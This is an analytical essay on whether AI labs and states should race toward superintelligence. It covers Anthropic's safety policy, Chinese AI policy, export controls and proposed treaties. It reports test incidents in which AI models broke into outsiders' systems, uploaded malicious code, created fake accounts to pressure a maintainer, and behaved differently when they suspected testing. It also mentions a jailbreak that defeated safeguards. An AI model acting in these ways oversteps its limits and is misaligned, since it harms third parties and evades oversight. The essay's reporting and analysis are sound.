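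On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models were available. The political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

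Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a version of the preemption argument. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up its promise to pause before it ever had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

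It still promises to delay in some situations, once a model can do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
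| A competitor is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown | No delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is the situation the preemption argument describes, and with leads of only a few months it is also the most likely one. The first row is a written promise to use a lead for safety, as in Alexander's plan C, but the promise applies only while the lead is large enough for Anthropic to be sure it is ahead.

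Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they thought it more honest to drop the promise than to keep it and then use the exception. Using the exception would also have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little danger. They value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports also cover models Anthropic uses only internally, if those models pose significant extra risk. But they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report finding the risk unacceptable would cause much less alarm if the company continued anyway. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's old policy will now copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.

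Anthropic's old promise was a poor guide to when it would slow down. The company's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period both came months after it had dropped the promise. But rivals and governments cannot plan around a delay that Anthropic is free to cancel, and a stock-market listing gives the company many more owners who may want the delay cancelled.

### Accidents during tests

If a careful laboratory is much safer than the others, its models should cause fewer or milder accidents. In 2026, models from four American developers entered real computer systems that belonged to outsiders.

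Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Benton considers that incident more severe than any of Anthropic's.

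*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a separate accident that the British government's AI Security Institute had while testing Mythos 5 in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

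Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until August 2026, thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. A simple calculation supports him by showing that one bad year is weak evidence of which laboratory is safer, even when one is twice as dangerous as the other. If two laboratories each have a 30% chance of a severe incident in a year, the chance that only the second has one is 21%. If the first laboratory's risk is 20% and the second's is 40%, that chance is 32%. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely should, after a year in which only the second laboratory had an incident, put a 60% chance on the first being safer.

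The number of incidents is no better as a measure, because a company that tests its models more, or reports more of what it finds, will appear to have more accidents. But the incidents do show that general caution did not prevent the basic mistake of giving internet access to a model that was trying to hack something.

Anthropic was not consistently candid afterwards. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, it blamed the misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, including the letter, Anthropic's heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the change to its pause promise, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

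### The case for Anthropic

Amodei answered Calvin on 21 October by listing nine decisions from the previous year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The clearest sacrifice of speed among them was delaying the Mythos models. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against the company.

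Other actions lost Anthropic customers or political support. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, supported California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and clashed with the Department of War. Desmarais reports that in February the company refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic kept to its position despite these serious penalties, but the government found another supplier almost immediately, when OpenAI signed its own deal with the department on 28 February.

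The other items on Amodei's list are his essay on AI policy, long published reports about models, support for export controls, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. These are weaker evidence that Anthropic stays careful under competition. Export controls hold back its Chinese rivals, so a company that cared only about winning might support them too, and giving away stock does not slow the company down. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and denies that they were schemes, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

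Amodei dismissed four of Calvin's complaints as ordinary business from before he called for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better: the letter to Congress, the comment about second place, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Outside evaluators can check some of this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had said in September that OpenAI would match the commitment. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*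 named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This is one of the better examples of what Amodei calls the race to the top, because a competitor publicly agreed to match a particular practice and adopted it within about two months.

Two independent comparisons from summer 2025 put Anthropic first by a small margin. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, had a panel of experts grade seven companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got higher than a D for preparing for existential dangers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

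These scores predate Anthropic's change to its pause promise, and they measure policies and practices, which may not track the chance of a catastrophe. If they are a rough guide, Anthropic has a much better reason to stay ahead of xAI or Meta than to race OpenAI. OpenAI is most often its closest competitor, and the difference *r* − *c* from the earlier test would be small for OpenAI.

### How needing to lead affects judgement

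Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains how sincere people could become less careful. The letter does not accuse the company of bad faith. It describes Anthropic's founding premise as sincere and Amodei as driven by "an immense care for the world".

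If Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Any decision that risks falling behind then has a moral downside as well as a commercial one, so it needs stronger justification. Zarkesh found it disturbing how much justification seemed to be needed. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh also blames competitive pressure for the loss of the pause promise.

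Anthropic justifies much of its speed by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead, so trusting OpenAI more would weaken the case for Anthropic's own work. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors. Individuals can be biased too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh recognised the extent of their own bias only after leaving.

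A company that overestimates how much safer it is than its rival could accept far too much risk. If a burst of speed would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and it is really five points safer than its rival, it should accept at most half a point of added risk. If it believes the gap is twenty points, it will accept up to two.

Zarkesh's current example is OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures, which laboratories normally guard closely. OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would publish theirs. Zarkesh called this a "true olive branch" and worried that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to any shared measure that might follow. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, which counts against Zarkesh's fear. Kaplan's objections to a perplexity limit are consistent with the fear, but OpenAI's own history supports them. The theory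 is hard to test by examining such arguments, because it predicts that biased people will make good ones.

Others who left offer some support. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Benton says that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. People who resign are more likely than average to be critical, and people who stay are more likely to approve. Zarkesh, for instance, gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for embedding evaluators, delaying a training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety, but still doubts that the world is better off because the company exists.

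### Racing under protest

A company that says it races only because it has no choice should want that to change. Soares therefore demands that anyone who takes on building superintelligence do everything possible to change the circumstances. Outsiders can look for evidence of this effort, since a company that hates the race should describe the danger plainly and campaign for rules that would end the race.

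Soares thinks Anthropic fails. He cites a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. According to Soares, Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Williams and Freund had made a related but milder criticism, arguing that if Anthropic dropped its pause promise because only collective action would work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

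Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and he has publicly called for laws to control the pace of development. But Mowshowitz did not think the leaked draft bill was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced.

The harshest public judgement came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Soares and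 Irving. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that Guillaume Verdon signed too. Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement that wants AI to go faster.

People who disagree that much about speed can still agree that a company's conduct does not match its advertising. That complaint is different from saying that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, which the statement also describes as racing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that gave Anthropic the highest grade in its comparison, could sign the statement without contradicting that grade, because a company can be the safest of a dangerous group. The preemption argument requires only that the company be safer than its competitors by enough to outweigh the danger that racing adds.

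### Conduct that would tell them apart

A company's behaviour is evidence of care to the extent that a careless company would not behave the same way. Nearly every large developer now publishes a safety policy. If 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would publish one, a reader who starts at 50% confidence that a company is careful should rise only to 53% after seeing its policy. If 60% of careful companies but only 20% of careless ones would hold back a finished model for months, seeing a company do so should raise the same reader from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the Mythos delay deserves more weight than any document Anthropic has published.

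A company's promise is evidence of how careful it is once keeping the promise would hurt its business. Neither OpenAI's promise to assist a rival nor Anthropic's promise to pause was tested this way, so nobody knows whether the companies would have kept them. Each company also kept the power to decide when its promise applied, and a promise would be more convincing if someone outside the company made that decision. Support for regulation is evidence of caution when the rule would burden the company more than its competitors, and evaluators are most useful when they can publish findings the company would like to hide.

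A developer's speed once it is ahead may be the most revealing sign of whether it is still careful. The preemption argument justifies going only fast enough to stay ahead of a careless rival, so a careful leader should slow down as its lead grows and move staff and chips from capability research to safety. A company that only wants to win would use the same lead to get further ahead. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the two kinds of company while the race is close, but evaluators with access to a company's internal records could see how it uses its computing power.

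## The argument in national policy

A company can let outside evaluators read its records, and an American court or legislature can force it to, but no outsider can force a state to. When people apply the preemption argument to countries, the careless actor they have in mind is nearly always China, and American regulators and courts can do little to make Chinese developers more careful. Unlike companies, states can also cut off a rival's supply of chips, sabotage its data centres or go to war.

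Fear of China justifies less speed than people often assume. It is a reason for the United States to stay ahead of China, but not for American companies to try to beat each other. If all American developers slowed down together by less than their lead over China, the United States would still be first.

### From the 2021 commission to the Action Plan

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country two generations ahead of China in making chips. They wrote little about losing control of AI, though they did want talks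 with China and Russia about how AI might affect a military crisis.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the growth model described earlier, brought superintelligence into the national argument. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and predicted that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expected the government to take over AGI development and wanted much stronger protection against Chinese spies. He also thought a large lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of that time for alignment work, while a two-month lead would be too short for that.

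Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The members would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and hold back their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with any country that supported them, until even their worst adversaries were better off joining. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War. A month later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

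The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is mostly a case for national advantage and only partly a preemption argument. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its more than 90 measures include fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also supports some research on controlling AI and some testing of frontier models for security risks, but someone who thought AI perfectly safe could agree with nearly all of the plan.

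President Trump made similar statements in autumn 2026. The day after Amodei called for a slower pace that September, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. That position would allow the United States to slow down as much as its lead permits, which is close to what Amodei wants.

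### Three fears about China

People who say China must not win may fear any of three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

| Fear | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| China gains a military advantage | A lead in AI becomes usable military power before others can respond | How fast armies adopt AI, and whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrents |
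| An authoritarian government controls a decisive technology | The winner can make its rule permanent, and an American winner would behave better | How each government uses AI at home, and what limits its power |
| Chinese developers are careless | They would take more risks with the same system than American developers would | Safety rules, test results and accidents |

The military fear does not depend on anyone being careful, so a Chinese general can have the same fear about the United States, with the same justification. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy and alliances.

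*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would be decisive only if it improved military power suddenly and made nuclear retaliation impossible. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems or interfere in time. Nobody has shown that AI can reliably find and destroy another country's nuclear submarines and missiles, so the fear of a decisive military advantage rests mainly on forecasts.

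There is better evidence for the fear of authoritarian control. The Chinese government already uses AI for mass surveillance and requires chatbots to follow its political line, so it would very probably use more powerful AI to tighten its control at home. It is much less certain that it would try to rule other countries. Katzke and Futerman would prefer a world led by a democratic United States to one led by China or Russia. But they doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Racing would also require them to build it quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

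Only the fear of carelessness is the preemption argument in its strict form, and it partly conflicts with the other two fears, because a government that loses control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anybody. Suppose that if China is first, there is a 40% chance that it loses control, and an 80% chance of permanent tyranny if it doesn't. The total risk is 40% plus 80% of the remaining 60%, or 88%. If the United States is first, suppose the chances are 30% and 20%, for a total of 44%. The difference is 44 percentage points, but it would be only 10 if loss of control were the only danger. With these invented numbers, most of the case for an American victory is political, and better Chinese safety work would not remove it.

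### Evidence about Chinese intentions and conduct

A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent policy has focused on applications. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, and was not a crash programme to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who calls the supposed race "the most dangerous fiction". Some Chinese companies have goals more ambitious than the government's plans. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence.

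Spending suggests a very unequal race. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Those figures leave out much government money and what large companies spend from their own budgets, but the gap in company spending was wide too. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend more than $300 billion that year alone. However, China's lower spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

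China's safety rules are stricter than American federal law in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The tests focus on political content, which has little to do with whether an AI system might escape human control. A national framework published in September 2025 does list loss of control among the risks, but it is voluntary. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to move faster in setting up a system for managing AI security risks.

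The record of Chinese laboratories gives some support to the fear that they are careless. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from summer 2025, described earlier, gave an F to both Chinese companies it covered, DeepSeek and Zhipu, a lower grade than any American company received. The institute cautioned that China has different rules and customs about what companies publish. That September, an American government testing centre reported that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so anyone can repeat the test.

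These results cover misuse and disclosure, not how a Chinese laboratory would handle a model that resisted control. The known break-ins of 2026, described earlier, involved models from American companies, but Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without reporting them. On present evidence, it's reasonable to think the leading Chinese developers are less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI, but not that they are much less careful than the least careful American developers.

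### The Chinese reply to calls for pacing

The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and said all parties should work together on AI.

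Amodei's essay gave Beijing grounds for suspicion. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese developers from renting computing power in other countries. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. A slowdown that preserves the American lead looks to China much like a plan to keep it behind. But that objection is about who gains from the plan, and Amodei could still be right that AI is dangerous.

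Specialists disagree about how firm the Chinese refusal is. In a joint interview, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said he thinks it reflects China's rivalry with the United States and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic danger in their own models. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Singer and Leavy disagree about what China would do if the United States slowed down, and there is hardly any direct evidence because the United States has never tried it.

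### Tegmark's suicide race

The most direct reply to the coalition strategy is that it doesn't matter who wins. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT, calls the contest a suicide race, one that would be disastrous for both sides if either finished. He thinks AI is such a race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. On his view, *r* and *c* in the earlier test are both close to 100%, so the gap between the two countries hardly matters.

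Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe companies that say they have a plan but must keep it from competitors, since a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner's AI stayed under control. This is a good argument against keeping a complete solution secret, but a weaker one against keeping part of a solution secret, because some alignment methods also make models more useful and could speed up a careless rival.

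His alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Regulators require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and an AGI developer would have to show that its system met a comparable numerical standard before being allowed to build or sell it. Governments could start without a treaty and harmonise their rules later.

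This requires regulators to tell a tool from an AGI, which has become harder now that companies sell agents that work for hours on their own. It also assumes that a government will restrain its companies even if a rival government doesn't do the same. If Tegmark is right about the danger, restraint is in the government's own interest. But a government that thinks the danger is 10% may decide to take the risk.

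A reader of the essay thought the main disagreement was whether losing control is more likely and more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader cited Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 5% to 25%, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs has a strong reason to race, but Tegmark does not, because he thinks loss of control is overwhelmingly likely if developers keep scaling up quickly.

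### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. These two beliefs motivate a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs make racing extremely dangerous.

If China believed that an American project would soon end its ability to defend itself, it would have good reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. China might not attack if it hadn't noticed the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. If Chinese spies succeed, the American lead disappears, and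 if they fail, China has more reason to attack.

The same beliefs make loss of control more likely. To be decisive, an AI has to outperform every army and every other AI at the time, which probably requires very rapid improvement, and control is hardest when improvement is rapid. Even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of the system, the danger to its democracy remains. An 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers would give only a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

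Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is holding back. Holding back is then the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace.

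The result depends heavily on how good it is to win alone. If winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only when *p* is above 50%. If it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and a state should always race. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think an American victory could go well, so they would choose a higher value than Katzke and Futerman do. *The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to think the value is low, but someone can accept both starting beliefs and still disagree about that value.

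Its conclusion is also limited to races to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without such a race, and most of the Action Plan is about that kind of advantage. They also assume that governments understand the danger, but *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. One optimist may be enough to start a race, as with the payoffs in the experiment discussed earlier.

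### Sabotage as a deterrent

Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, later opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to dominating the world with AI, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

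If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, a country cannot gain a decisive advantage by going faster, because rivals become more likely to attack its AI projects as it gets closer. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It presents MAIM partly as a description of the current situation and partly as a system that governments should make more stable, for instance by agreeing on which actions would provoke an attack.

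Critics doubt that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A state has to know what will provoke an attack, and its rival has to detect the provocation in time and be willing to act. AI progress happens inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and it has no single visible step like a missile launch. An attacker might therefore strike too late or mistake a commercial data centre for part of a bid for dominance.

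Sabotage may also only delay its target. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran's nuclear program continued. If the United States is seven months ahead, an attack that delays it by two months would still leave it five months ahead and much more hostile. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. People who favor speed can answer that China would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power over a forecast. That is reasonable, but it implies that China doesn't regard American superintelligence as a threat to its survival, while the American case for racing usually treats Chinese superintelligence as a threat to American survival.

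### Export controls

A country can lengthen its lead without going faster if it slows its rival down. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said that if export controls put the United States two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making AI safer. He admitted the plan might be futile. By his own figures, the lead in autumn 2026 was still rarely more than a year.

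There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what its American competitor Nvidia sells.

Smugglers have also evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. DeepSeek trained V3, which became the basis of its best-known model, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. Controls on the number and quality of chips therefore did not stop a skilled team from building a strong system. A chip shortage does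 more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls. The gap has averaged about seven months since 2023, which could mean either that the controls prevented China from catching up or that they made little difference. The controls also had drawbacks. China put $47 billion into a new chip fund in 2024, and it will depend less on American suppliers if that investment succeeds. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI wins, and criticises American policymakers for treating the competition as zero-sum.

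The American government has not consistently acted on the belief that whoever wins AI wins everything, either. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a far better chip than the controls had previously permitted, in return for a quarter of the revenue. That would be very little compensation if the belief were true. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

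Unlike racing, export controls need not make American AI riskier. In the earlier test, they can raise *q* while leaving *dc* at zero, as long as American developers don't also hurry. They do make China more hostile, which may raise *dr*. They are still a better way to get a lead than speed, but a lead makes people safer only if someone uses it to slow down.

### Verified limits and Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed proposal for a joint slowdown. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he speaks only for himself. The plan is a story running to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

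The two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is practical because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then find existing chips using sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips go into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but Alexander says it could be ready in one or two years.

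The agreement sets a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and both countries raise it at the same time. Progress is deliberately quick in the early 2030s, then stops in the middle of the decade at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Like plan C, this plan slows down later, but it allows years of alignment research instead of the weeks or months that plan C hopes to gain from a lead.

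In this story, China has two reasons to accept the plan. Its leaders also worry about the speed of change, and they are behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The second reason makes the plan harder for Washington to accept, because the United States would be giving up its lead. To agree, an American president would have to believe that the lead is too short to be useful or that winning the race is too dangerous.

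A country might hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and keep training in secret. Better methods would have to make those chips about 67 times as productive to match the country's original stock, which takes six doublings. The secret project would catch up in about six years if the methods' efficiency doubles every year, or about twelve if it doubles every two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The agreement therefore cannot last forever without becoming stricter. Alexander also expects it to weaken politically, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia did.

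A stricter draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt dangerous AI progress until it could continue safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI. This would remove the risk of raising the ceiling too early, but it would also give both governments less to gain from staying in the treaty.

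Both proposals depend on inspections, and experts disagree about how well those would work. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now, since the companies closest to superintelligence use the same data centres for research and for their customers. Inspectors would have to see a great deal, and a government may refuse if they could also learn military secrets. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. But an agreement does not need perfect inspections to be better than a race. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical example, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the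 United States does not. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. The companies made voluntary safety commitments, and Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the year to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model, as noted earlier, suggests that it will not change the pace. If a government or the companies later adopted a limit, the auditors could help check that the companies were following it.

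The Accord came a few days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

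Neither announcement mentions inspections, a slower pace, or a limit on training. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, says that a real slowdown would need companies to agree on what pacing means, someone to check that they comply, and a government willing to enforce the rules and seek agreement abroad. The Accord provides part of the checking, and the two governments could use the talks to discuss the rest.

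The incident channel may matter more than the talks. Singer thinks signs of danger in Chinese models may well change Beijing's position. If each government reported serious accidents promptly, the other would learn about dangers its own developers might soon face. But an honest report also reveals to a rival what the reporting country's best models can do, and neither government has said which incidents it would report.

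## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

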